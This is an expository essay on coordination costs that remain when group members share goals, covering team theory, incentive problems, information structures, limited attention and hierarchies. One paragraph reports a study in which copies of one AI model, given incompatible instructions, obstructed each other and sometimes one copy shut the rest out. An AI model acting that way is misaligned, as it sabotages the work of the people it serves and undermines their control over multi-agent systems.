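# Coordination costs that remain when all agents share the same goals

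## Conflicts of interest and the costs that remain without them

Coordination costs are the losses a group incurs in fitting its members' actions together, such as hours spent in meetings, duplicated work, and opportunities missed because the person who knew of them never met the person who could use them. In real groups, these losses are mixed with losses from incentive conflict, which arise because members want different things. An employee may prefer rest to work, and a manager may want a larger budget than the firm ought to grant. A residual coordination cost is the part of a group's shortfall that would remain if every member wanted exactly the same outcome. Better pay schemes and closer monitoring address incentive conflict but may leave the residual cost unchanged. The distinction underlies a recent debate over whether many copies of one AI model would work together far better than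 people do.

### Teams and games

The formal study of groups without conflict goes back to the economist Jacob Marschak, whose *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) examined a deliberately simple form of organization as a first step towards harder cases. Marschak and Roy Radner (1972) define a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests" (quoted in Levenson, 2011, *The Economic Analysis of Teams*). Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, adds that the members share beliefs, control different decisions, and may act on different information. Common beliefs are a separate assumption, since people who want the same thing can still disagree about the facts. It is therefore safer to leave this assumption out and define a team as a group whose members have one common objective but may hold different information and control different decisions.

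Radner places the theory of teams between the theory of individual decision, which has one decision-maker, and game theory, which has several, each with their own payoff. A team has several decision-makers who share a single payoff. They have no reason to exploit one another, but they still have to predict one another, because the best action for one often depends on what another does.

Economists also use the word "team" more loosely. As Levenson points out, *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) applies it to any group of individuals whose productive inputs are related, and the members of these teams have sharply opposed interests.

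### What shared goals remove

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, traced the incentive problem to the debate over socialist planning. Economists in that debate argued mainly about whether a central bureau could gather and process enough information to run an economy, but the debate also involved motives. A bureau that issues detailed instructions depends on the accuracy of a vast number of reports, while one that leaves decisions to local agents has to motivate them to decide as the plan requires. Groves saw the same problem in any large organization whose members have different information, make different decisions and may have aims that differ from the organization's. He described the head's task as finding pay rules that lead employees to behave as if they formed a team.

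His main case is a conglomerate, a set of units linked only through a head office. Each manager observes the conditions of one unit and reports to the head, who makes a decision that affects every unit. A manager who cares only about the unit's own profit may gain by sending a false report. Suppose the head has one machine to assign, which would add 4 to unit A's profit or 10 to unit B's. A's manager claims that it would add 12 to A's profit, and gets it. Unit A gains 4, but the firm earns 6 less than if unit B had received the machine.

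Two common ways of paying people handle conflicts of interest badly. Paying a fixed wage and dismissing people for wrong decisions works only if the head knows what the right decision would have been, and in a complex organization the head's knowledge comes from the people being judged. Paying everyone a share of total profit doesn't require that knowledge, but it spreads the loss from one member's bad decision over everyone. Groves proved that a conglomerate can use pay rules that make accurate reports and correct decisions each manager's best choice, and that the head needs no additional information to apply them.

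Holmstrom studied effort where Groves had concentrated on reports. Border (2004), in notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the argument in full. Each of *n* members, with *n* greater than one, chooses an effort level *a*ᵢ at a personal cost *v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ). Together the efforts produce an output *x*. Nobody can observe another member's effort, so pay can depend only on output: member *i* receives *s*ᵢ(*x*), and the shares add up to *x*. The efficient effort levels maximise output minus the total cost of effort, which requires for every member

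∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*a*ᵢ).

A member who looks only to personal gain stops working at the point where

*s*ᵢ′(*x*) · ∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*a*ᵢ).

Both conditions hold only if *s*ᵢ′(*x*) = 1 for every member, so that each receives the whole of any extra unit of output. But the shares sum to the output, so these derivatives sum to one, and they cannot all equal one if there is more than one member. In a partnership of ten with equal shares, a member whose extra hour would add 100 to output receives 10 of it. If the member values the lost rest at 30, the member won't work the extra hour, although the group would have gained a net 70.

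This short proof covers only smooth sharing rules. Border also gives a general proof, which relies on nobody being able to tell who shirked. When output falls, every member's share must therefore be cut by enough to have deterred that member from shirking, and these cuts add up to more than the lost output. The problem can be solved by no longer dividing the whole output among the members. If each receives a fixed sum when output reaches the efficient level and nothing when it falls short, no member gains by shirking. Holmstrom saw this as a role for an owner who stands partly apart from the workers and can run a scheme that does not balance its budget. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that this remedy does not work in general when members dislike risk.

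Now suppose that all ten partners care only about total output minus the total cost of effort. The extra hour adds 100 and costs 30, so whoever can work it does. Holmstrom's problem disappears because his model contains no other difficulty. Every member already knows how effort turns into output and which effort levels are best. In Groves's conglomerate, giving the managers one goal stops the false reports, but each manager still knows only one unit's conditions, and the head still has to hear from all of them before deciding anything.

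### The replacement test

A thought experiment can separate losses caused by incentive conflicts from residual coordination costs. Suppose each member of the group were replaced by one who cared only about the group's outcome but was otherwise identical, with the same knowledge, skills, working hours and means of communication. Any losses that remained would be residual coordination costs.

In symbols, let *W* be the value the group achieves now and *W*ᴿ the value it achieves after the replacement. Let *W*\* be the value it could achieve if a single mind held all the members' information and directed them without delay or error. Then

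*W*\* − *W* = (*W*ᴿ − *W*) + (*W*\* − *W*ᴿ),

where *W*ᴿ − *W* is the loss from incentive conflict and *W*\* − *W*ᴿ is the residual coordination cost.

A worker who shirks is the easy case. The replacement works the hour that is worth working, and the loss is gone.

When a manager hides bad news, the problem is mostly a conflict of interest, since a replacement who shared head office's goals would have no wish to hide it. Some of the problem may remain, because the replacement still has to notice that the news matters to someone else, write it down and get head office to notice it among many other reports. If the original manager kept quiet partly because they didn't know who needed the news, replacing them doesn't fix that part.

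Two departments may fail to exchange data for different reasons. If they are competing for the same budget and guard their figures, giving them shared goals would lead them to share the data. If neither knows what the other holds, or their records are in incompatible formats, shared goals alone would not help. Knowing that the departments don't exchange data is therefore not enough to tell whether shared goals would solve the problem; the cause must also be known.

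When two rescue crews search the same valley, the replacement changes nothing, because both crews already want only to find the missing party. Suppose the party is in the north valley with probability 0.6 and in the south valley with probability 0.4, and that a crew always finds the party if it searches the right valley. Both crews know this, but they can't contact each other, and each goes to the likelier valley. They succeed with probability 0.6, though they would have been certain to succeed if they had split up. If each crew takes the other into account and independently picks the north valley with probability 0.6, the probability of success rises to 0.76, which is the best they can do by randomizing without a way to tell their roles apart. One radio message, or a standing rule that the lower-numbered crew goes north, raises it to 1. The crews agree on the goal and the facts, so the whole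 loss comes from not having settled who searches where.

Replacing a group's members removes conflicts of interest only if the new members want the same things, and making them alike does not ensure that. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which copies of one model (running instances with the same trained weights) received incompatible instructions for the same piece of software and obstructed one another's work. Some of the conflicts ended in a truce, and others ended only when one copy shut the rest out.

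Nobody can carry out the replacement on people, but psychologists have come close from the opposite direction, by keeping the motives and removing the need to coordinate. Their work began with a puzzle from an early study by Ringelmann. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports that people in this study pulled on a rope with 63 kg of force alone, 160 kg in threes and 248 kg in eights. Compared with the sum of their solo efforts, pairs lost about 9 kg, threes 29 kg and eights 256 kg. Groups of these sizes have 1, 3 and 28 links between members, so the loss grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of links. The psychologist Ivan Steiner pointed out this fit, which looks like strong evidence that group members were failing to pull at the same moment and in the same direction.

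A 1974 experiment by Ingham and colleagues gave evidence against that reading. They blindfolded people who were pulling alone and led them to believe that others were pulling too. Bad timing could not reduce their force, yet they pulled at 90% of their solo force with one imagined partner and at 85% with several. Real groups in the same research reached 91% in pairs and 78% in sixes. Latane and colleagues concluded that reduced effort explained virtually all of the loss. That fits the pairs well, but in groups of six reduced effort accounts for about 15 of the 22 percentage points, and poor coordination could explain the rest. Latane and colleagues also noticed a flaw in the design. Participants who were not pulling stood and watched, so a person who pulled alone had the largest audience and may have tried harder because of it. In their own study, they kept the audience constant while people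 shouted in real and imagined groups, and found both reduced effort and losses from poor coordination.

A loss that grows with group size is therefore not necessarily a coordination cost. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) make a similar point from theory in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*. When an employer can observe only joint output, small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones, so large organizations can do worse because of an incentive problem that shared goals would remove.

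### How much of the trouble is about information

John Wentworth, writing on the online forum LessWrong, has argued that most coordination costs would remain without conflicts of interest. His *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* (2019) collects cases in which nobody involved seems to want the failure. A car dealership's marketing staff advertise particular cars, but the sales staff work elsewhere and don't know which cars are being advertised. During the American invasion of Grenada, the army and the marines had incompatible radios, so by his account an army officer who needed the marines had to walk to a pay phone and call through Fort Bragg. Econometricians have methods that would help biologists with large data sets, but the two groups hardly ever talk.

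Wentworth sorts the obstacles into three kinds: people cannot find the right party among millions, they know who it is but have no channel to it, or they have a channel but no common language or data format. He contrasts these with the textbook coordination problem of two people who must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. A dictator could solve that problem by naming a spot, just as a dispatcher could solve the problem of the rescue crews, but an order would not help a small firm find the customers who would love its doilies. The number of possible matches is enormous and each arises only rarely, so often nobody knows there is something to gain until someone goes looking for it.

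A commenter on the post saw little justification for the word "usually". The commenter argued that information problems nearly always come with imperfect agreement on goals and doubt about whether the other side will keep its word, and that these cause the information problems. Wentworth replied that both kinds of problem arise because people now deal with more partners and meet each of them less often. This weakens the penalty for letting someone down and leaves less time to learn what any one partner knows or needs. He granted that trust and alignment play a part, but held that most real cases would be solved if the right two or three people spent a day talking in one room, and that most of them would be glad to do so.

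Neither side offers a count of cases, so "usually" is a judgement. Wentworth adds indirect evidence in a later post, *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* (2020). He notes that entrepreneurs, managers, investment bankers and property developers all earn high pay, and he describes connecting people as their main job. Their pay shows that coordination is valuable, but it does not separate the two kinds of cost, because someone who gets suspicious parties to sign a contract also earns a fee. One commenter on that post lists trust and credentials among the things a coordinator needs and cannot easily obtain.

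Part of the disagreement depends on when we imagine loyal agents replacing the real ones. If perfectly loyal officers had taken over on the day of the Grenada invasion, their radios would still have been incompatible, so the loss is residual. But if the services bought different radios years earlier because neither would give way to the other, loyal purchasing officers at that time would have prevented the problem, and the commenter would be right about its origin. Given enough time, people who share goals can repair many communication channels that they could not repair on the day. Shared goals help less with the search problem, because the biologist and the econometrician have no conflict and still do not know that they should meet.

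### The residual costs

The costs that can survive the replacement fall under seven heads:

- Information: members observe different things, and no one sees the whole.
- Attention: each member can take in only a limited amount of what others report.
- Routing: a problem has to reach someone who can solve it, and whoever holds it may not know who that is.
- Computation: finding the best joint plan takes work, even for someone who has all the facts.
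- Communication: messages take time, go astray, and need a language that both ends understand.
- Aggregation: the group has to turn many judgements and scattered pieces of evidence into one decision.
- Serial steps: some tasks cannot start until others finish, however many members stand ready.

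## Acting on different information towards one goal

Marschak and Radner's theory of teams can be used to calculate how much a group loses because its members know different things. The theory assumes that the members share a goal. According to Radner, it covers how to divide decisions and information among them and which rules are efficient under a given division.

### States, information structures and decision rules

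Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, gives a compact statement of the model. A state of the world, *s*, describes everything that bears on the result and lies outside the members' control. All members assign it the same probability, *p*(*s*). The information structure η specifies what each member observes or is told before acting, so that member *i* receives η*ᵢ*(*s*) in state *s*. A decision rule δ*ᵢ* tells that member what to do for each thing it might observe. The common payoff *u* depends on the state and on everyone's actions. With *n* members, the expected payoff is

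Ω(η, δ) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*s*, δ₁(η₁(*s*)), …, δₙ(ηₙ(*s*))).

A team member has to take the same action in any two states it cannot tell apart. A single agent with all the information would not face this restriction, and in the theory, the restriction is the only reason the team does worse than that agent.

The value of an information structure, *V*(η), is the highest expected payoff any set of rules can achieve with it. If providing the information costs *C*(η), the net value is *V*(η) − *C*(η). Giving a member more information cannot lower *V*, because the member can ignore it, but it can lower the net value. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, call one structure more informative than another if it lets every member draw finer distinctions between states. Many pairs of structures cannot be ranked this way, such as when one gives the buyer more information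 and the other gives the seller more. Varaiya thought searching in general for the structure with the highest net value was not a well-posed problem. He preferred to ask when one structure does better than another whatever the payoff. For a particular team with a known payoff, though, the net value can be calculated directly.

### A team of two

Suppose two engineers design two parts of one machine, and the parts have to fit together. Tests tell engineer 1 the width *x*₁ that would suit the first part best, and tell engineer 2 the best width *x*₂ for the second part. Both numbers are deviations from a standard size. They are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The engineers choose widths *a*₁ and *a*₂, and both want to minimise the loss

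(*a*₁ − *x*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *x*₂)² + *c*(*a*₁ − *a*₂)².

The squared differences between *a* and *x* measure how badly each part does its own job, and the remaining term measures how badly the parts fit together. The number *c*, which is zero or positive, sets the interdependence, or how much one engineer's best action depends on what the other does.

If the engineers pool their information, each knows both *x*₁ and *x*₂. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to each action to zero gives

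(*a*₁ − *x*₁) + *c*(*a*₁ − *a*₂) = 0 and (*a*₂ − *x*₂) − *c*(*a*₁ − *a*₂) = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *a*₁ − *a*₂ = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/(1 + 2*c*). Each part's width then differs from its own best width by *c*|*x*₁ − *x*₂|/(1 + 2*c*), and the total loss is *c*(*x*₁ − *x*₂)²/(1 + 2*c*). The average of (*x*₁ − *x*₂)² is 2, so the expected loss is 2*c*/(1 + 2*c*).

With private information, engineer 1 knows only *x*₁. Because the signals are independent, *x*₁ gives no clue to what engineer 2 will do, and engineer 1 can only allow for the average of *a*₂:

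*a*₁ = (*x*₁ + *c*·E[*a*₂])/(1 + *c*).

Engineer 2 reasons the same way, and the two equations both hold only if both averages are zero. Each engineer therefore chooses *x*/(1 + *c*), moving part of the way back towards the standard size. The expected loss is 2*c*/(1 + *c*), of which 2*c*²/(1 + *c*)² comes from the parts' own jobs and 2*c*/(1 + *c*)² from the misfit.

| Interdependence *c* | Loss with pooled information | Loss with private information | Value of pooling |
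|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.82 | 0.87 |

At *c* = 1, the residual coordination cost is 0.33. The rest of the loss, the pooled loss of 0.67, would fall on a single designer too, because the two parts suit different widths. If exchanging the two test results costs more than 0.33, the engineers do better not to exchange them.

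If engineer 1 reports *x*₁ and hears nothing back, the best rules at *c* = 1 reduce the expected loss from 1 to 0.83, exactly halfway to the loss when both engineers report. Each report therefore lowers the loss by 0.17. A good rule can also replace some communication. If both engineers ignored the problem of fit and each chose their own *x*, the expected loss would be 2. Choosing *x*/2 instead cuts it to 1 without any message.

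At *c* = 0 the cost vanishes because neither engineer needs to know what the other knows, even though they still know different things. The cost would also vanish if *x*₁ and *x*₂ were always equal, since each engineer would then know the other's result. The cost therefore arises only when there is both different information and interdependence.

### When no member can improve the result alone

The private rules came from working out each engineer's best response to the other's rule. A set of rules is person-by-person optimal if no member can improve the expected result by changing only its own rule. It is team-optimal if no other set of rules does better. Every team-optimal set is also person-by-person optimal, but a person-by-person optimal set may not be team-optimal.

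For example, two offices must each choose file format A or format B. The firm gains 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B and nothing if they differ. If both have chosen B, an office that switches alone reduces the gain from 6 to 0. Both offices want the gain of 10 and know how to get it, but neither can get it alone. Similarly, neither of the rescue crews that picked a valley at random could raise the chance of success by changing only its own plan.

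Radner found conditions that rule out such traps. He published the result in 1962, and Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, restate it in terms of costs. In terms of payoffs, a set of rules is team-optimal if:

- the team is static, meaning that no member's action affects what another member observes;
- the payoff is concave and differentiable in all the members' actions taken together;
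- the expected payoff has an upper bound, and it stays finite when the rules change slightly;
- the rules are stationary: whatever a member observes, a small change in its action has an expected marginal effect of zero.

To see why these conditions suffice, compare the current rules δ with any alternative δ′, and imagine moving a small distance from one towards the other. The expected payoff initially changes at the rate

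Σ*ᵢ* E[(∂*u*/∂*aᵢ*) · (δ*ᵢ*′ − δ*ᵢ*)].

The change in member *i*'s rule depends only on what member *i* observes. For each such observation, stationarity makes the average of ∂*u*/∂*aᵢ* zero, so every term in the sum is zero. A concave function that starts out flat along a line cannot rise along it, so δ′ cannot be better than δ.

Concavity has to hold for the actions jointly. The payoff −*a*₁² − *a*₂² + 4*a*₁*a*₂ is concave in each action separately, and when both actions are 0, neither member gains by changing its action alone. If both move to 1, the payoff rises from 0 to 2. The engineers' problem meets the joint condition, so no other private rules can do better than theirs. Their rules are also unique, because strict curvature leaves only one person-by-person optimal solution in the class of teams that Radner studied, as Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues (2015) report in *On the Existence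 of Optimal Policies*. They add that linear rules are optimal in static teams with quadratic costs and normally distributed variables, though Witsenhausen found a dynamic team with the same kinds of costs and variables whose best rules are not linear.

Person-by-person optimality becomes a weaker test as a team grows. Sanjari and Yüksel study teams with infinitely many members, where the cost is averaged across members. A change by any finite number of members does not affect that average, so bad rules can pass the test too. Sanjari and Yüksel therefore look for optimal rules in finite teams and prove conditions under which the limit of those rules is optimal for the infinite team. They find that identical rules are optimal when costs are convex and the members' positions are symmetric. This result does not apply to choices like the one facing the rescue crews, who need different instructions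 because going to a point halfway between the two valleys would not help.

### Communication as a scarce resource

Economists had long justified decentralization by the cost of moving information. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, noticed that they nevertheless looked for procedures that would reach the fully optimal allocation with as few messages as possible, which makes sense only if messages cost next to nothing. If messages cost more, the best attainable plan should be different, because some improvements would not be worth the communication they require. Arrow credited team theory with bringing these costs into the allocation problem. It does so by fixing the communication channels and the amount of information they carry, then looking for the best decisions within those limits.

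In Arrow's example, each of several managers controls one resource and knows only its supply. Making a unit of the joint product takes one unit of every resource, so joint output equals the smallest contribution, and anything contributed beyond that is wasted. Each resource also has another use, worth *wᵢ* per unit, and the *wᵢ* add up to less than 1. With full information, every manager would contribute an amount equal to the smallest supply. Without it, Arrow showed, the best rule is a common ceiling *x*\*: contribute your whole supply up to *x*\*, and put the rest to its other use. The best ceiling satisfies

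P(all supplies exceed *x*\*) = Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢ* · P(supply *i* exceeds *x*\*).

The left side is the chance that a slightly higher ceiling would add to joint output, and the right side is the expected value given up elsewhere.

Suppose the supply of each of two resources is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each resource is worth 0.25 per unit in its other use. The condition gives a ceiling of 0.5. Expected output is then worth 0.354, compared with 0.25 if the managers never produce jointly and 0.417 if they know both supplies. Full information would add about 0.063, so a reporting system that cost more than that would leave the team worse off.

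The same example shows why Radner needed a differentiable payoff. Any common ceiling between 0 and 0.75 is person-by-person optimal. A manager who contributes more than the other's ceiling wastes the excess, and one who contributes less gives up joint output that is worth more on average than the other use. At a ceiling of 0, the managers make no joint product, and neither can change that alone. Arrow's payoff is concave, but it has a kink where the contributions are equal, so poor rules can be person-by-person optimal. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* shows how to find the best rules when a payoff consists of linear pieces that meet at kinks.

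Arrow also considered partial reports, in which each manager sends a centre an imperfect signal of their supply, and the centre computes a new ceiling and sends it back. A more accurate signal raises the expected payoff but usually costs more. He called the choice of signals important and difficult, and found little to say in general beyond the need to compare gain with cost.

### Prices and demands as messages

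Economists who defended market socialism described planners who announce prices, hear how much each enterprise wants at those prices, and adjust the prices until demand matches supply. Groves and Radner studied how much a team can achieve if everyone has to act after a single exchange of this kind.

In their simplest model, a resource manager divides a total supply *K* among *n* enterprises. Enterprise *i* receives *Kᵢ*, and its manager makes a local decision *Lᵢ*, such as the choice of a production technique. Its output is

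2μ*ᵢᴸLᵢ* + 2μ*ᵢᴷKᵢ* − *Lᵢ*² − *Kᵢ*² − 2*qLᵢKᵢ*.

The enterprise manager knows the two random parameters μ*ᵢᴸ* and μ*ᵢᴷ*, which describe local conditions, and the resource manager knows *K*. All these quantities are independent deviations from their averages. The number *q*, between −1 and 1, measures how much the best technique depends on the amount of the resource received.

The resource manager announces a price, from which the enterprises can work out *K*. Each enterprise replies with the amount that maximises its profit at that price. The resource manager can recover one number from this demand, ν*ᵢ* = μ*ᵢᴷ* − *q*μ*ᵢᴸ*, but not the two separate parameters μ*ᵢᴷ* and μ*ᵢᴸ*. Groves and Radner compared this exchange with three other information structures. The gains in the table illustrate their result for *q*² = 0.25, when each local parameter has variance 1 and total supply has variance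 *n*.

| Information structure | What enterprise manager *i* knows | What the resource manager knows | Gain, *n* = 2 | Gain, *n* = 10 | Gain, *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | Own parameters | Total supply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One price and one round of demands | Own parameters, total supply | Total supply, every ν*ᵢ* | 1.68 | 14.77 | 164.70 |
| Full reports to the resource manager | Own parameters, total supply | Everything | 1.68 | 14.77 | 164.70 |
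| Complete communication | Everything | Everything | 1.92 | 15.25 | 165.25 |

No message that an enterprise could send at that point, even a full report, would achieve more than a demand does. The best allocation gives each enterprise an equal share of the supply, adjusted in proportion to the gap between its ν*ᵢ and the average, so the resource manager doesn't need the separate parameters.

Complete communication does better than a single exchange because, in a single exchange, each enterprise manager has to choose a technique without knowing what the others demanded or exactly how much of the resource will arrive. As the number of enterprises grows, their average demand becomes easier to predict, so each manager can forecast their allocation more accurately. The total loss stays below a fixed limit while the value of communicating keeps growing. In the table, a single exchange captures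 88% of the gain from complete communication with two enterprises, 97% with ten and 99.7% with a hundred. If *q* is 0, the technique doesn't depend on the allocation, so a single exchange loses nothing.

This is strong evidence that a team can sometimes manage with very little communication, but the result depends on the structure of the model. Because output is quadratic and local conditions are independent, the resource manager needs to know only one number about each enterprise. Groves proved approximate versions for other kinds of output, and the joint paper extends the main results to many resources and dissimilar enterprises. If the enterprises reported first and the resource manager then replied, the team would do as well as it would with complete communication. Groves and Radner excluded that order because they wanted to study a limited exchange.

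The result also does not show that a market alone would lead the enterprise managers to the decisions that are best for the team, because those decisions do not maximise the managers' profits at any single price common to all of them. The model assumes that the managers follow the team's rules. Groves and Radner suggest picturing each manager as a computer that an engineer has programmed to serve the whole system.

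### What the theory leaves out

Someone has to write those programs. Pratt and Zeckhauser describe a centre that works out the joint distribution of everything the members might observe, then specifies which messages each should send and how each should act. This work is not counted in *V*(η) − *C*(η), because *V* already assumes the best possible rules. In the engineers' problem, it takes a few lines of algebra. In general, as Arrow points out, the designer has to choose functions, whereas ordinary optimization involves choosing numbers. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The members also have to receive the rules before they act.

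Varaiya wrote that calculating the best rules for a team seemed to take considerably more effort than calculating the best decisions for one agent, although some work on teams implied that dividing decisions among agents would save computation. On his view, a designer would choose a team only when physical or institutional constraints prevented one agent from making all the decisions. He noted that, seventeen years after Marschak's paper, the literature regularly cited only two applications, one to airline reservations and one to a sales organization.

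He wanted the theory to cover members who exchange messages and revise their decisions as they go. One of his examples was a set of distant oscillators that have to run at the same frequency. Each could follow a master clock or adjust towards an average of the frequencies it receives from some of the others. With averaging, if a link breaks, the oscillators within each connected part still run at the same frequency as one another. A model in which members receive their information once and then act cannot represent this gradual adjustment.

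The theory also places no limit on members' ability to process the messages they receive. It can include a cost for sending a report, but it assumes that the recipient understands the report at once and draws every correct inference from it. The resource manager in Groves and Radner's model handles a hundred demands as easily as two. Groves and Radner acknowledged that they had not modelled the technology for processing information, and left it to future research. Without a limit on processing, and with free messages, the members could send everything they knew to one person, who could then make every decision.

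## Limited attention and span of control

Herbert Simon, who studied how organizations make decisions, argued in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so attention becomes scarce wherever information is plentiful. A coordinator who receives all of a team's reports has limited time to read them, even if the coordinator and the team want exactly the same things. Any reports that don't fit in that time wait or go unread. This limits the coordinator's span of control, which is the number of subordinates or subordinate processes they handle directly.

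### What a manager chooses to read

*A Theory of Hierarchies Based on Limited Managerial Attention* (Geanakoplos and Milgrom, 1985) added limits on managers' attention to team theory and kept the assumption that managers have no conflicting objectives. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) explains the model through a firm that divides a resource among *n* shops. Shop *i* has an ideal amount γ*ᵢ*, and giving it *xᵢ* instead costs the firm (*xᵢ* − γ*ᵢ*)². The top manager divides the resource among divisions, and managers below divide each share further until it reaches the shops. Each manager can read only a limited set of figures about the units below. The manager gives each unit its expected ideal amount, then spreads any surplus or shortage across the units in proportion to the number of shops in each.

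Suppose a single manager supplies all *n* shops, the total supply is exactly what the firm expected to need, and the shops' ideal amounts vary independently. If shop *i*'s ideal amount has variance σ*ᵢ*², reading its figure lowers the expected cost by σ*ᵢ*²(1 − 1/*n*). A manager with time for only a few figures should therefore start with the least predictable shops. If the shops' variances differ, each further figure lowers the expected cost by less than the one before.

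Adding a top manager can also help less as divisions grow, because a manager who can read only a few shops' figures learns less about each division. Suppose there are two divisions of *m* shops each, every shop's variance is 1, and the division managers know their own shops perfectly. If nobody moves resources between the divisions, the expected cost is 2. A top manager who knew every shop's figure would cut it to 1. One who can read only four shops' figures saves 2/*m*, which is 1 when each division has two shops, 0.2 when it has ten and 0.02 when it has a hundred.

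The full saving returns if the top manager can read one total for each division. In Van Zandt's example, every manager can read three such totals and has three direct subordinates, each a shop or another manager. With this structure, *r* managers can divide the resource among 2*r* + 1 shops without error, so one manager can serve three shops and four can serve nine.

Limited attention alone does not set a best size for the firm. According to Van Zandt, Geanakoplos and Milgrom found one only under three further conditions: the shops' figures are independent and statistically alike, managers can see figures for single shops but not totals, and the hierarchy is balanced, with equal spans at each level. If hierarchies can be unbalanced, two firms can always gain by merging. The head of one firm reports to a manager in the other, and that manager can shift resources to or from the new subsidiary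 using only what is already known about the existing units.

### Combining reports takes time

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as information processors with limited capacity. He measured an organization's efficiency by the number of processors it uses and the delay between receiving information and carrying out the decision.

Suppose a firm needs the sum of 40 sales figures that arrive at once. In each cycle, a manager can read one figure, or one colleague's subtotal, and add it to a running total. One manager alone would take 40 cycles. Eight managers can each read five figures in the first five cycles, which leaves eight subtotals. In the sixth cycle, four of them each add a colleague's subtotal to their own, leaving four. Two managers do the same in the seventh cycle, and one finishes the sum in the eighth. If seven of the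 managers had instead reported directly to the remaining one, that manager would have needed five cycles for the raw figures and seven for the subtotals, or twelve in all.

In general, when *P* managers share *N* figures equally, this method takes *N*/*P* cycles to read the figures and log₂*P* cycles, rounded up, to combine the subtotals. For 10,000 figures:

| Managers | Cycles spent on raw figures | Cycles spent combining | Total cycles | Items read by all managers |
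|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 7 | 107 | 10,099 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10,999 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 13 | 15 | 14,999 |

The first 99 extra managers save almost 9,900 cycles, while the last 4,000 save five. Those 4,000 also increase the total reading by more than a third, because each one produces another subtotal that somebody has to read.

Adding 10,000 figures takes at least 15 cycles, no matter how many managers share the work. After one cycle, a manager's running total covers at most one figure. Each later cycle can at most double the number of figures covered, by adding a colleague's total of the same size. After *t* cycles the total covers at most 2*ᵗ*⁻¹ figures, so 10,000 figures need 15 cycles. The minimum delay grows with the size of the problem, even with unlimited processors working in parallel. Radner (1996) called this the "iron law of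 delay" in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*. It applies to any operation whose partial results can be combined in any grouping, such as adding numbers or finding the largest.

A wide span at the top makes the delay much longer. If 1,000 managers read equal shares and 999 of them report to the head, the job takes 1,009 cycles instead of 20. In the faster arrangement, the head has only ten direct subordinates, who differ in rank because some have combined many colleagues' subtotals and others none. Van Zandt reports that the efficient networks in Radner's model are uneven hierarchies of this kind, in which every manager, including the head, reads the same amount of raw data. However, Patacconi describes a case in which greater urgency widens the best span and flattens the hierarchy.

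Addition is an easy case for a hierarchy, because a subtotal is one number no matter how many figures it sums. A report on a lawsuit or an engineering fault usually has to get longer or leave something out as it covers more. Real coordinators may therefore fall behind sooner than this calculation suggests.

### Decisions based on old data

Delay matters because conditions change while managers work. Radner gave the example of a firm that takes a year to process its recent sales figures and then finds its production plan obsolete. He also observed that sending memos had become much easier than processing them, so making messages even easier to send would not remove the delay. He concluded that, except in the smallest organizations, using all the available information for every decision would be inefficient, so different people would have to make different decisions from different parts of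 it.

Van Zandt calculated how computation delays affect a firm that repeatedly reallocates resources among its shops. If each addition or multiplication takes one period, a central office that allocates directly to *n* shops needs 4 + log₂*n* periods. With 1,024 shops, it acts on data that are 14 periods old. If the firm groups the shops into 32 divisions of 32, each division office can divide its own share using data only nine periods old, but the centre's data are 18 periods old and the number of calculations rises from 3,073 to 3,201.

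If 90% of any deviation carries over to the next period, a reading that is 14 periods old has a correlation of 0.23 with current conditions, compared with 0.39 at nine periods and 0.15 at 18. Division offices therefore make better local decisions, but the centre makes worse decisions about how much each division should get.

In this model, all processors share one memory, and communication costs nothing. Dividing up decisions helps only because calculation takes time. With either two or three levels, the cost per shop eventually rises as the firm grows, even if managers are unpaid. Allowing more levels removes any limit on size when managers are unpaid, but the top office's decisions lose value as delays accumulate. If managers are paid, the firm has a best size, which is smaller when conditions change faster.

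### Specialists and divided attention

A group can save attention by having each member read only one kind of material. Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont studied this in *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994). People process familiar kinds of information faster, but specialists must also read one another's reports. Suppose each case has a legal file and a technical file. A generalist takes four minutes to read each file, or eight minutes per case. A specialist takes three minutes per file, so two specialists spend six minutes on a case, plus the time one of them needs to absorb the other's summary. Specialization saves labour only if absorbing the summary takes less than two minutes.

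Extra managers may also be worth having even when they don't speed up any single answer. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* notes that an organization may hire them to handle a faster flow of tasks. This can affect the shape of the hierarchy. Van Zandt reports that Bolton and Dewatripont found more regular hierarchies when the same network has to process one problem after another.

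Members who run separate tasks also have to decide whose work to follow. *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2013) considers a team whose tasks must fit together, like the two engineers' parts, but whose members have limited attention for following one another's work. It shows that this limit leads the team to focus on some tasks and gives rise to leadership.

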